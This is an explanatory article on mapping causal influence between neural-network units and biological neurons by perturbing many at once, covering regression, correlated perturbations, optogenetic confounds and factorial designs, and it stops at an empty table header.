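# Perturbing many units at once to map influence between neurons in neural networks

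## What an influence map records, and why units are perturbed together

An influence map is a table that records how much each unit in a neural network changes the activity of other units. Each column represents a source unit, which the experimenter perturbs, and each row represents a target unit, whose response the experimenter measures. Researchers map artificial networks to learn how a trained model produces its output, and brain tissue to learn how neurons affect one another. The obvious way to fill in the table is to perturb one unit at a time and measure all the others. In simultaneous perturbation, researchers instead change many source units at once, vary the pattern from run to run, and separate the units' effects statistically afterwards.

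A unit in an artificial network (an artificial neuron) holds a single number, its activation. The network computes this number by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds into it by a number called a weight, adding the products, and passing the sum through a nonlinear function. One common function, the rectifier, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Units computed at the same stage form a layer. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, while a recurrent network, like the brain, has loops. In a living circuit, the unit is a neuron, its activity is its firing, and synapses take the place of weights. A run is one pass of the network, or one trial in a living circuit, under one perturbation pattern.

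A unit's activations are a poor guide to what it does, so learning how it affects the rest of the network requires changing it. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) removed units from image classifiers, singly and in groups, and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing units that responded only to one kind of image, such as cats, reduced accuracy no more than removing units with no obvious preference.

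### Influence as an average causal effect

The definition comes from the study of causation. For a source x that is either on or off, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, use the standard average causal effect on a target y:

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

For units with continuous activations, this becomes the target's average activation with the source set high, minus its average activation with the source set low. The E is an average over whatever else varies (the inputs, the states of the other units, and any noise). The "do" means that the experimenter sets the source's value, replacing the one the network would have given it. Without the "do", the formula would only compare times when the source happened to be high with times when it happened to be low, and two units that share an input would appear to influence each other even when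 neither does.

An influence is therefore defined only after someone chooses the high and low settings and the conditions to average over. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a target equal to the product of two sources, y = ab. Raising a from 2 to 3 raises y by 5 when b is 5, and by 100 when b is 100. To handle this, they average over b. If b takes the two values equally often, the influence of that change in a is 52.5. This average is correct but matches neither case, so whether it is useful depends on the question being asked.

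As the experimenter makes the change in the source smaller, the ratio of the change in the target to the change in the source approaches a partial derivative. The table of these derivatives for all pairs of sources and targets is the Jacobian. It is the influence map for infinitesimal changes, and it holds at one operating point, which is the pattern of activity around which the changes are made. In the product example, the derivative with respect to a is b, so it changes whenever b changes.

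### Why a weight is not an influence

The weights alone do not determine an influence map, because a source's effect on a target also depends on the target's other inputs. Suppose a target with a rectifier receives input from a source through a weight of 0.5, and let r be the sum of its other inputs' contributions. The experimenter moves the source from 0 to 1. If r = 2, the target rises by 0.5. If r = −3, the total input stays below zero and the target does not change. If r = −0.25, the target rises by 0.25, but the Jacobian does not capture this effect because the derivative at the starting point is zero.

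Neuroscientists face the same gap between wiring and effect. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, point out that the wiring map of the fly brain shows the routes by which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly they do. *A view of Neural Networks as dynamical systems* (2009) adds that a synapse may carry no clear influence, and that one neuron may effectively act on another without a synapse between them. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, checked this on an artificial recurrent network whose weights they knew. They trained a second network to predict its signals, perturbed this surrogate one unit at a time, and compared each prediction with an unperturbed baseline. The resulting map correlated at 0.95 with the map they got by perturbing the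 original network. Both maps resembled the weights but did not match them, which Luo and colleagues attributed to nonlinearity and noise.

### Direct and total influence

One unit can influence another without a direct connection because effects travel through intermediate units. Suppose A feeds B, and both feed C, with b = 2a and c = 3b − 4a. Raising A by 1 raises B by 2, which adds 6 to C, while the direct connection from A to C subtracts 4. The total influence of A on C, through all paths, is +2, and the direct influence, through that connection alone, is −4. Both values are correct, even though their signs differ.

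*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines total and direct effects by what the experimenter does with the other units. In both cases the experimenter sets the source, but lets everything downstream respond for the total effect and holds all other units at their previous values for the direct effect. There is also an indirect effect, measured by keeping the source at its old value and giving the intermediate units the values they would have taken after the change. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true in the chain example (−4 + 6 = 2). This requires additivity, meaning that the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. If C is the product of A and B, and B copies A, raising A from 0 to 1 raises C by 1 even though the direct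 and indirect effects are both zero. Such a departure from additivity is called an interaction.

Total and direct influence can differ in real models. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers, the parts of a language model that carry information between words, in a model with 7 billion parameters. (An ablation replaces a component's signal with zero, its mean, or a value from another input.) In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, changes later in the network restored about 70% of the support that the ablation had removed from the model's preferred next word. Those layers would therefore look minor on a map of total influence but not on a map of direct influence. The 70% figure is for whole layers, so it does not carry over to single units.

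Some evidence, from one model and one grammatical task, favours direct over total influence for tracing how a model does a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both kinds of influence among roughly the thousand most relevant units of Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject. Keeping only the strongest tenth of the direct connections preserved over 80% of the model's behaviour, and using total influence did worse.

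### Clamping and additive perturbation

The two ways to change a unit, clamping and additive perturbation, give different maps in the chain. Clamping fixes the unit's activity at a chosen value. In the formal definition that McGrath and colleagues use, this value replaces the function that normally computes the unit, so nothing upstream can affect it. An additive perturbation adds an amount to the unit's activity and leaves its incoming connections working.

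Suppose the experimenter changes A and B in the same run. Clamping B stops A from affecting C through B, so the measured influence of A on C is the direct one, −4. Only adding something to B lets B still respond to A, so the measured influence is the total one, +2. This difference disappears when A and B are in the same layer of a feedforward network, because units in the same layer don't feed each other.

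The clamped value matters too. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing a unit at its average activation hurt performance more than fixing it at zero. They also added random noise to all units at once, but used this to measure how fast accuracy fell as the noise grew. Mapping influence from such an experiment requires recording what each unit received in each run and relating it to each target.

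### The cost of one unit at a time

The influence map between a layer of 4,096 units and a later layer of the same size has 16,777,216 entries. Perturbing one unit at a time takes a baseline run and 4,096 further runs for each input. Each further run fills a whole column of the map, because the experimenter can read every target unit at once. Averaging over 1,000 inputs takes about 4.1 million runs, and more if noise makes repeats necessary.

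With simultaneous perturbation, the experimenter randomly sets each of the 4,096 units high or low in every run. After 1,000 runs, each unit has been high about 500 times and low about 500 times, so the same runs can be used for all 4,096 comparisons. Each run can use a fresh input, so the same runs also average over inputs. The drawback is cross-talk, the noise added to each unit's comparison by the other 4,095 units' effects on the target. Random assignment makes this noise average out, but the number of runs saved depends on how large the noise is.

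For a noiseless network and a single input, 4,097 separate runs are hard to improve on, because they give every entry without cross-talk. There is more reason to perturb units together when runs are noisy, when the average has to cover many inputs, or when only the largest influences matter.

Living circuits are noisy, and recording time is short. Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, introduced "influence mapping" in the visual cortex of awake mice. They used light to make one chosen neuron fire and imaged the response of its neighbours. *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex* later used the same approach and targeted about 30 individual neurons in a typical session. The fly brain has around 10^10 pairs of neurons. Pospisil and colleagues calculate that a single experiment would identify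 the whole map if it stimulated every neuron independently and observed them all, but they doubt that current optics allow this.

Activating a group of neurons may also have effects that activating a single neuron does not. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* notes that most cortical synapses are weak, so adding spikes to one neuron could have a substantially different effect from activating ten. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that, across more than 1,000 stimulated groups in 15 mice, the effect on the surrounding network depended on the size of the group. Perturbing neurons together may therefore measure influence in a network state that perturbing them one at a time never produces.

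### When automatic differentiation is enough

Automatic differentiation can compute the Jacobian of a differentiable artificial network without perturbation if the network's code and weights are open. It applies the chain rule to every arithmetic step of a run and returns derivatives that are exact up to rounding. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one target with respect to all 4,096 sources, so 4,096 passes give the full Jacobian for one input. If the only target is a single number, such as the model's error, one pass is enough. In *JLence*, an individual's small-scale replication of work on language-model Jacobians, small explicit perturbations agreed with the computed derivatives to within about 1–2%.

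Arora and colleagues report that computing derivatives through a long series of separate calls leaves much of the hardware idle. They also freeze the nonlinear parts of the model during the backward pass, so their connection strengths are not the plain Jacobian. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) similarly blocks some gradients to obtain a nearly exact linear description of a model at a given input. Gradient tools may thus measure something slightly different from the effect of a small change to a unit.

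Perturbation is still useful for measuring the effects of finite changes, including ablations, which a derivative can get badly wrong (as with the rectifier above). It also works where the chain rule does not apply, as with units that fire or stay silent at a threshold, and in closed systems that let a user alter activity but not compute gradients. *Gradient learning in spiking neural networks by dynamic perturbation of conductances* uses small perturbations of many spiking neurons at once to estimate derivatives from the outcome alone.

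Averaging over contexts is a weaker argument for perturbation, because derivatives can be averaged too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages Jacobians over 1,000 prompts, on the grounds that a single prompt mixes a representation's general effect with its use in that one context. Perturbation adds an average of finite effects, with a new context in every run. Living circuits have no program to differentiate, and *Connectomes*, a review of wiring maps, treats perturbation as the only way to recover a causal map of how strongly neurons affect each other.

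Simultaneous perturbation gives a valid map under four conditions:

1. The experimenter assigns each unit's perturbation independently of the other units' perturbations and of anything else that affects the targets.
2. The perturbed units have no uncontrolled influence on one another before the experimenter reads the targets.
3. The effects of the perturbed units add up, or the experimenter explicitly defines each entry as an average over the states of the other units.
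4. Nothing from one run carries over into the next.

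## Why independent random perturbations separate the effects

Independent assignment lets the experimenter recover each unit's influence from runs in which every unit was changing. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the change in a target's activity, y, is a weighted sum of the perturbations plus noise:

y = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ + e

Here dₖ is how much the experimenter perturbs source unit k in a given run, wₖ is that unit's influence per unit of perturbation, and e is everything else that affects the target. The experimenter chooses the d's, observes y, and wants to know the w's. Each d is random, has mean zero, and is independent of the other d's and of e.

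To find the influence of unit i, multiply both sides by dᵢ and average over runs:

E[y dᵢ] = wᵢ E[dᵢ²] + (the sum, over every other unit k, of wₖ E[dₖdᵢ]) + E[e dᵢ]

The average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. Every E[dₖdᵢ] is therefore 0 × 0, and the noise term disappears for the same reason. Because the perturbations average zero, E[y dᵢ] is the covariance of y with dᵢ, and E[dᵢ²] is the variance of dᵢ. This leaves:

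Cov(y, dᵢ) / Var(dᵢ) = wᵢ

The other units shift the target by the same average amount whatever the value of dᵢ, so their cross-talk cancels on average. Some error remains in any finite set of runs, but it shrinks as the number of runs grows.

If each perturbation takes only two values, the estimate simplifies to a difference in means. The experimenter groups the runs by whether unit i was high or low, subtracts the target's average in the low runs from its average in the high runs, and divides by the distance between the two settings. The other units have the same mix of settings in both groups, so their contributions cancel.

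Take the target y = 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are perturbations of +1 or −1. There are four possible patterns:

| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The target averages 2 when x₁ is high and −2 when it is low. A difference of 4 over a distance of 2 gives an influence of 2. For x₂ the averages are −1 and 1, which gives an influence of −1. The covariance formula gives the same results, since y times x₁ averages (1 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2 and y times x₂ averages (1 − 3 − 3 + 1)/4 = −1. Random assignment produces the four patterns equally often only in the long run, but a designed set can balance them exactly.

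The difference in means doesn't require the units' effects to be additive. In the earlier example, where the target equals ab, setting a to 2 or 3 independently of b gives a difference of 52.5, a's average influence over the two states of b.

Least squares estimates all the influences together, by finding the set of w's that best predicts y across all the runs:

ŵ = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀy

D is a table with one row per run and one column per source unit, and y is now the list of the target's responses. The product DᵀD measures how strongly each pair of perturbations varied together. With independent perturbations, its off-diagonal entries average zero, and the formula reduces to the covariance formula. In any finite set of runs, though, random patterns are somewhat correlated by chance, and least squares corrects for this. If the target is additive and noiseless, and the runs include as many linearly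 independent patterns as there are source units, least squares recovers every influence exactly.

### Correlated perturbations

If the two perturbations in the example have a correlation of r, the cross term no longer vanishes, and the simple estimates become 2 − r for unit 1 and 2r − 1 for unit 2. At r = 0.8, the two perturbations have the same sign in 90% of runs, and the estimates are 1.2 and 0.6. Unit 2 therefore appears to raise the target, although it actually lowers it. More runs only bring the estimates closer to these wrong values.

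Least squares repairs the damage by solving two equations:

w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.2

0.8w₁ + w₂ = 0.6

The solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The repair relies on the 10% of runs in which the signs differ, so noise affects it more than it would with independent perturbations. At r = 1 there are no such runs, so the target always equals x₁. That result fits any pair of influences that adds up to 1, such as 2 and −1 or 1 and 0, and the correct pair can't be identified without outside information.

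The repair also requires a record of every perturbation correlated with the one of interest. An experimenter who doesn't know that unit 2 was changing can put only x₁ into the least-squares formula, and gets 1.2 again.

Le Cun, Galland and Hinton used this repair in *GEMINI*, an early method for training networks without a backward pass. They injected small independent noise into the first hidden layer only, and it became correlated in later layers because units there share inputs. At each layer they fitted the change in the network's error to that layer's noise by least squares, which works with correlated noise where simple averaging does not. However, a layer of 16 units can induce at most 16 independent directions of perturbation in the next layer. If the next layer has 64 units, no number of runs can separate all their effects. They therefore required each hidden layer to be no wider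 than the one before it.

The method was tested on images of handwritten digits, with 64 perturbations per image. The estimated derivatives pointed within about 20 degrees of the true direction for the output layer and the second hidden layer, but only within 50 degrees for the first hidden layer. That layer had 64 units, so there were as many unknowns as perturbations.

Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, give the general form of this bias. For small perturbations, the average product of noise and response equals the Jacobian multiplied by the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is independent and has equal variance across units, this average is the Jacobian times a constant. If the noise is independent but larger for some units, their columns are too large relative to the others, and dividing each column by its unit's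 noise variance corrects this. If the noise is correlated across units, the columns of the average are mixtures of the Jacobian's columns.

Kang and colleagues deliberately correlate the noise. They confine it to the directions in which a layer's activity naturally varies, because the derivatives of a trained network lie largely in those directions. A network that learned to classify small images from these estimates did substantially better than one that used independent noise, and approached the accuracy of ordinary training. However, confining the noise permanently biases the estimate. In their approximate analysis, the estimate's direction converges to the true one under independent noise, while confined noise always misses the part of the derivative outside the chosen directions. Confined noise can suit training, which needs a useful direction quickly, but it suits an influence map less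 well, because noise with fewer directions than there are units can't separate every unit's effect.

Their argument also counts against independent perturbations. Training never exposes the later layers to patterns outside the natural directions, so their response to such patterns mostly reflects the network's random starting weights. Independent perturbations include many of these patterns. The resulting map may correctly average over the applied patterns but still include influences the network seldom uses on real inputs.

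### Correlated natural activity

The derivation requires the perturbations to be independent. The units' own activities can be as correlated as they like. Suppose two source units always have the same natural activity, a, and the experimenter adds independent perturbations d₁ and d₂. The target from the earlier example becomes:

y = 2(a + d₁) − (a + d₂) = a + 2d₁ − d₂

Without perturbations, the target equals a, and each unit appears to have an influence of 1. With perturbations, the covariance of y with d₁ gives 2 and with d₂ gives −1. The shared activity is now part of the noise, and so is any unrecorded input that drives both a source and the target. Such an input would make an estimate based on natural activity unreliable.

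This protection lasts only if the experimenter regresses the target on the assigned perturbation, d₁, and not on the unit's resulting activity, a + d₁. If a, d₁ and d₂ each have a variance of 1, regressing y on a + d₁ gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 2.

In a living circuit, the experimenter often controls only a stimulus that makes a neuron more likely to fire. The stimulus can serve as an instrumental variable if it changes the source neuron's activity, affects the target only through the source, and shares no causes with the target. The source's influence on the target is then the stimulus's effect on the target divided by its effect on the source. Pospisil and colleagues propose this method for the fly brain. They show that regression on natural activity is biased when unobserved causes drive several neurons, while the instrumental estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate.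 In their whole-brain simulation, convergence was very slow because each neuron has a huge number of potential targets. They therefore use the fly's wiring map as an initial guess. To the degree that the map is right, the estimate needs orders of magnitude less data, and with enough data it still approaches the true value even if the map is wrong.

### A simulation with known connections

Benjamin, Liu and Kording, in *Tutorial 1*, of a Neuromatch Academy unit on network causality, tested random perturbation on a small simulated network. The network had six units, and each step followed the rule:

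x(t+1) = σ(A x(t) + ε)

A is the matrix of connections, ε is fresh independent noise with variance 1, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each of the 36 possible connections existed with probability 0.1, and all connections had the same strength.

The simulation lasted 5,000 steps. On every second step, the program clamped all six units to independent random values of 0 or 1, and the network then computed the next step on its own. This gave about 2,500 pairs of pattern and response. For one source unit, Benjamin and colleagues took each target's average one step after the source was 1 and subtracted its average one step after the source was 0. For the whole matrix, they used correlation coefficients, which are proportional to the difference in means when the source has two values. The estimated entries correlated at 0.988 with the true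 ones.

Separating the effects depends on timing as well as randomness. Clamping every unit erases the network's previous state, so nothing carries over from one pair to the next. Reading the targets one step later gives the perturbed units no time to affect one another, though feedback would affect later readings.

The method recovered the pattern of the matrix but not its scale. A missing connection gives an expected difference of zero, because the source's setting is independent of everything that reaches the target. A positive connection always gives a positive difference, because the sigmoid rises everywhere. But the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so the difference is much smaller than the connection strength. For a target whose only input is a connection of 0.5, the difference is about 0.10. The slope also depends on the target's other inputs, so two equal connections can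 produce different estimates. Correlation coefficients distort the estimates further because they are also divided by the target's own spread. Every connection here had the same strength, so the figure of 0.988 is evidence that the method finds connections, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would rank strong and weak ones correctly.

The tutorial's text and code use opposite layouts for the matrix A, so anyone reusing them should check its orientation. The text defines Aᵢⱼ as the effect of unit i on unit j, but the code multiplies A by the column of activities, which makes Aᵢⱼ the effect of unit j on unit i. Columns of A are therefore sources and rows are targets, as in the influence map defined earlier. The estimated matrix has the opposite layout, so the code transposes A before comparing the two. To check the layout in any program, one can set one unit to 1 and the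 rest to 0, multiply, and see whether the result matches a column or a row of the matrix.

In *Tutorial 2*, the same team left out the perturbations and correlated each unit's activity with every unit's activity one step later. For six units, the result's agreement with the true matrix was 0.96, so the small network barely needed perturbation. For 100 units, the agreement fell to 0.36, which the team interprets as correlation failing to capture causation in large systems.

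Sampling noise probably explains most of that fall. The code rescales the matrix to keep the network's dynamics stable, which leaves each connection in the larger network with a strength of about 0.09. Connected pairs then have correlations of about 0.02, while chance produces correlations of about 0.014 over 5,000 steps. Even without confounding, these two values would give an agreement close to 0.36. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that perturbation works better than observation, because independent noise dominates every unit's activity and leaves few misleading correlations to remove.

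### When one light drives many neurons

Experiments on brain tissue can badly violate independent assignment. In optogenetics, researchers make neurons sensitive to light, then use light to make them fire. A wide beam perturbs many neurons at once, in nearly the same pattern on every trial, and the experimenter usually records only some of them. Least squares can't correct for either the repeated pattern or the unrecorded neurons.

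*Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the bias in a simulation of three neurons. Light drove neurons A and B, but only B excited neuron C. An ordinary difference in means and a standard analysis of spike timing both estimated that A had a positive influence on C.

Even when the light is placed close to the neuron of interest, it also activates many distant neurons. Light intensity falls roughly with the square of distance, but the number of neurons at a given distance grows with its square, and the current in each neuron falls more slowly than the light. Lepperød and colleagues calculate that the neurons 500 micrometres away contribute more activation in total than those 100 micrometres away. Weaker light still affects many distant neurons, and it makes the wanted signal smaller.

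Their remedy uses the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike when a neuron is unable, or less able, to fire again. If a pulse of light arrives just after A has fired, A misses it while other neurons respond. Whether A was refractory can therefore serve as an instrumental variable:

influence = (E[Y | ready] − E[Y | refractory]) / (E[X | ready] − E[X | refractory])

X records whether the source fired during the pulse, and Y records whether the target fired just afterwards. The estimate is valid if refractoriness changes the source's response, affects the target only through that response, and shares no causes with the target. The effect must also be linear or meet a similar restriction on how it varies. The condition about shared causes is the doubtful one, because network activity that makes the source fire just before the pulse may also affect the target.

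To reduce this problem, Lepperød and colleagues add a difference-in-differences correction. They subtract the target's activity in the preceding time window from its activity after the pulse, and compare these changes between refractory and ready trials. They correct the source's response in the same way. This removes any difference between the two sets of trials that existed before the response. The correction assumes that, without the source's spike, the target's activity would have changed by the same amount in both sets.

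In the three-neuron network, the instrument alone estimated A's influence on C as slightly negative. The combined method estimated A's influence as near zero and B's as positive, both correct. Across 480 simulated networks of different sizes and strengths, with five neurons stimulated in each, the combined method had significantly lower errors for excitatory connections than the alternatives. Lepperød and colleagues took the true values from isolated pairs of neurons, so effects that travelled through third neurons counted as errors.

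The errors grew as the light reached a larger share of the neurons and as the network's activity became more correlated. For inhibitory connections, the ordinary difference in means with the same before-and-after correction did better than the instrument. The estimates took around a million pulses to converge, or about 14 hours of stimulation at the simulated average interval of 50 milliseconds. Lepperød and colleagues had no recordings with known connections to test the method on. They recommend it for small or sparse systems, or for stimulating a local cluster of perhaps ten neurons, but not for densely stimulated mammalian cortex. Assigning the perturbations independently, where the equipment allows it, avoids the need for these assumptions.

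### Effective information between layers

Independent perturbations can also measure how much one group of units affects another. *An information integration theory of consciousness* defines effective information as the information that a target group carries about a source group when the source group's units are replaced with independent noise. Since the target group does not affect the noise, any information the two groups share must come from the source's effect on the target.

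Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, applied this to the layers of artificial networks. They set the units of one layer to independent random activations at maximum entropy, so that every possible pattern was equally likely. They computed the mutual information between that layer and the next, which is how much knowing one layer's state reduces uncertainty about the other's.

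Effective information captures joint effects that a covariance misses. Suppose a target equals x₁x₂, and both sources are +1 or −1 at random. The target has zero covariance and zero mutual information with each source alone, but the two sources together determine it, so the effective information is 1 bit. The paper's preprint measures such effects as the information between the whole layers minus the sum of the information in all separate source–target pairs. The result can be negative. For example, it is −1 bit when two targets copy the same source, because the pairs add up to 2 bits while the layers share only 1 bit.

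The measure doesn't replace an influence map, because it doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, or how much the target's activity changes. It also takes a lot of computation, because it requires estimating how often each pattern of activations across a layer occurs. If the program sorts each activation into eight bins, a layer of six units has 262,144 possible patterns, and each extra unit multiplies that number by eight. Marrow and colleagues used 10 million noise samples for each measurement and found that this was enough for layers of up to six units. They had to shrink their digit images to 5 by 5 pixels to keep the calculation feasible.

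## Blocks, factorial designs and the choice of perturbation patterns

Independent random perturbations separate the units' effects on average, but with a limited number of runs, differences between inputs and chance overlaps between patterns also affect the estimates. Agricultural statisticians faced similar problems in the 1920s and 1930s when they compared fertilisers on uneven land. They compared treatments only within small patches of similar soil and planned which combinations to apply.

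Fisher's *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation* (1932) describes an acre of wheat that Mercer and Hall grew at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. They treated the whole acre alike and harvested it in 500 small plots. Yields ranged from about 27 bushels per acre in the poorest areas to about 37 in the best. With such differences in the land, a useless fertiliser could look effective if it happened to be applied to the best areas.

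Neighbouring plots tended to be alike, and the randomised block design takes advantage of this. The experimenter divides the land into blocks of neighbouring plots, with one plot per treatment in each block, and assigns the treatments at random within each block. Comparing treatments only within blocks removes the effect of differences between blocks, and randomisation keeps the remaining differences from systematically favouring one treatment. Senn (2014), in *Fisher's game with the devil*, quotes Fisher's extreme version of the argument: the experiment remains unbiased even if the Devil chooses the yields of the plots, as long as the experimenter then assigns the treatments at random.

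A pea trial in Yates (1935), *Complex Experiments*, illustrates how much blocking can improve precision. The trial had six blocks of four plots, with a variance of 68.66 between blocks and an error variance of 15.44 within them. If the same treatments had been randomised over the whole field, the error variance would have been about 27, as estimated by a method that Yates applies to other trials. The trial would then have needed about 75% more plots for the same precision.

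### Inputs as blocks

In a network, each input can serve as a block, because a target's activity differs between inputs even without perturbation. The perturbation patterns are then the treatments. This extends the reasoning of Fisher and Yates, who wrote about crops.

The experimenter runs each input once without perturbation and subtracts the target's activity in that run from its activity in the perturbed runs on the same input. Suppose a target rises by 2 for each unit of perturbation to A and falls by 1 for each unit of perturbation to B, on top of an amount that depends on the input:

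| Input | A | B | Unperturbed target | Perturbed target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The perturbed activities alone give A an influence of 3 and B an influence of 2, so B appears to raise the target. The differences give the correct values, 2 and −1. Random assignment would also produce the correct values with enough inputs, but subtraction does so with four.

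Subtraction is less helpful when runs are noisy, because the unperturbed run adds noise of its own. Let b be the variance between inputs and e the variance of the noise in one run. The activity in a perturbed run has variance b + e, while the difference between a perturbed and an unperturbed run on the same input has variance 2e. If each input gets only one pattern, half of all runs must also be unperturbed. Ignoring cross-talk, subtraction then improves the estimates only if b is more than three times e. An artificial network without noise always meets this condition, but a living circuit may not.

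It takes less compute to run each pattern and its exact opposite on the same input and take half the difference between the two results. The input's contribution cancels without an unperturbed run, and both runs carry information about the perturbations. But each pair contributes only one new pattern, so cross-talk averages out over half as many patterns.

The error calculation has to match the experiment's layout. Fisher notes that some early analyses of field trials left differences between blocks in the estimated error, even though the layout had already removed them from the comparisons. The same mistake in a network experiment would make a precise map look unreliable. Subtracting each input's average before computing the error avoids this, as does giving each input its own constant in the least-squares fit.

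Blocks remove only what an input adds to the target. The influence itself can still vary between inputs. For example, a source has no effect through a rectifier on inputs where the rectifier's total input is far below zero. Yates points out that the error term in a block experiment formally consists of interactions between blocks and treatments. In a noiseless network with one pattern per input, the leftover variation therefore comes from influences that differ between inputs and from any interactions between units that the fit leaves out. To measure how much an influence varies between inputs, an experimenter has to run enough patterns on each input to make a separate map for that input.

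### A run sets many factors

A perturbation experiment is better described as a factorial design run in blocks than as a classic block design, in which each plot receives one treatment from a short list. In a factorial design, each thing the experimenter varies is a factor, each of its settings is a level, and a treatment is a combination of levels. Here the source units are the factors, and each run gives every unit its own setting. With two settings for each of 4,096 units, there are 2^4096 possible patterns, and no input can receive them all.

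Fisher argued for factorial designs in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), against the common advice to test one factor at a time. Their main advantage is that the same runs can be used for several comparisons. Gunter (2018), in *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility*, compares two ways of using eight runs to study three factors in a laboratory experiment: the batch of a reagent, the temperature, and whether a test molecule is present. Changing the batch and temperature separately gives two pairs of runs that differ only in the batch. The factorial design gives four such pairs, across two temperatures instead of one.

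A one-at-a-time experiment can also mislead if the factors interact. In the pea trial, nitrogen raised the yield by about 8.0 pounds per plot without potash, but by only 3.3 pounds with it. Yates notes that someone who had tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have called its effect trivial. This difference was small enough to be chance, so the trial illustrates the risk but doesn't prove that these fertilisers interact. An influence map made by perturbing one unit at a time carries the same risk, because it measures each unit's influence only while the others are at their normal activity.

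### Interference between runs and between units

Causal analysis of a factorial experiment usually assumes that one subject's outcome doesn't depend on another subject's treatment. *On finite-population Bayesian inferences for 2ᴷ factorial designs with binary outcomes* (2018) states this no-interference assumption and a second requirement, that each treatment has only one version. Statisticians call the subjects, such as plots or patients, "units". In a perturbation experiment, the counterpart of a statistician's unit is a run, not a neuron.

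For runs, the assumption requires that the pattern in one run not affect the response in another. A feedforward network with fixed weights normally satisfies this, because it computes each run from scratch. But some networks rescale activations using averages over all the inputs in a batch, so perturbing one input's run can change the results for the others. A recurrent network may start a run from the state where the last one ended, and a living neuron may respond less if it has just fired. Randomising the order of the runs keeps such carry-over from systematically favouring one pattern, but resetting the network or waiting longer between trials removes the cause.

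The assumption allows perturbed neurons to affect each other within a run, because the treatment is the whole pattern and the response can depend on any combination of settings. These effects change only which kind of influence the map shows. It shows total influence if the perturbations are additive, but excludes influence through the other perturbed units if the experimenter clamps them.

Clamping easily meets the requirement that each treatment have a single version, because "high" always means the same activity. A pulse of light, however, may produce one spike in one trial and three in the next, so the estimate is the average effect of the pulse rather than of a fixed number of spikes.

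### Main effects and interactions

Statisticians call a factor's average effect, taken over the settings of the other factors, its main effect. *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines it by imagining the outcome under every possible combination, and subtracting the average for the half with the factor low from the average for the half with it high. Take a target that responds to three units, A, B and C, each set to −1 or +1:

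y = 2A − B + 1.5AB

C has no influence. Each unit of perturbation to A raises y by 3.5 when B is +1 and by 0.5 when B is −1. A's influence is the average of these, 2, and the interaction between A and B is half their difference, 1.5.

Effects as statisticians define them can differ from these numbers by a factor of two. A main effect measures the full change from −1 to +1, so A's main effect is 4. Pashley and Bind (2019) note in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* that a regression on factors coded −1 and +1 gives half the factorial effect. The regression coefficient is the influence per unit of perturbation, as in the covariance formula.

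The average also depends on how often the other units are high. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) makes this explicit by weighting the combinations of the other factors. With B high in half the runs, A's average influence is 2. With B high in 90% of runs, it is 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.2. Anyone reporting a map therefore needs to state how often they used each setting.

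If there are no interactions, every choice of weights gives the same answer. Yates warned that statisticians assume additivity provisionally rather than deriving it from the data. He considered it a good approximation for fertilisers, but thought it "rather rare" for interactions to be certainly negligible.

### Aliasing in four runs

Three units with two settings each have eight possible patterns. An experimenter who can afford only four might set A and B to all four combinations, and choose C by multiplying them, so that C = AB. Each unit is then high in two runs and low in two, and no two units are correlated. With the target above, the results are:

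| A | B | C = AB | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −4.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2.5 |

The covariance formula gives 2 for A and −1 for B, both correct. For C it gives (0.5 + 4.5 − 1.5 + 2.5)/4 = 1.5, although C has no influence. The column for C equals the product of the columns for A and B, so we can't use these data to distinguish C's influence from the interaction between A and B. Statisticians call two such effects aliases.

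Pashley and Bind use the same four-run design and give the general rule that the expected estimate of a main effect is that effect plus or minus each of its aliases. In this design, A is also an alias of BC, and B of AC. The estimates for A and B were correct only because those two interactions were zero. Repeating the four runs a thousand times would reduce noise but leave C's estimate at 1.5.

The remedy is to add the same four patterns with every sign reversed:

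| A | B | C = −AB | y |
|---|---|---|---|
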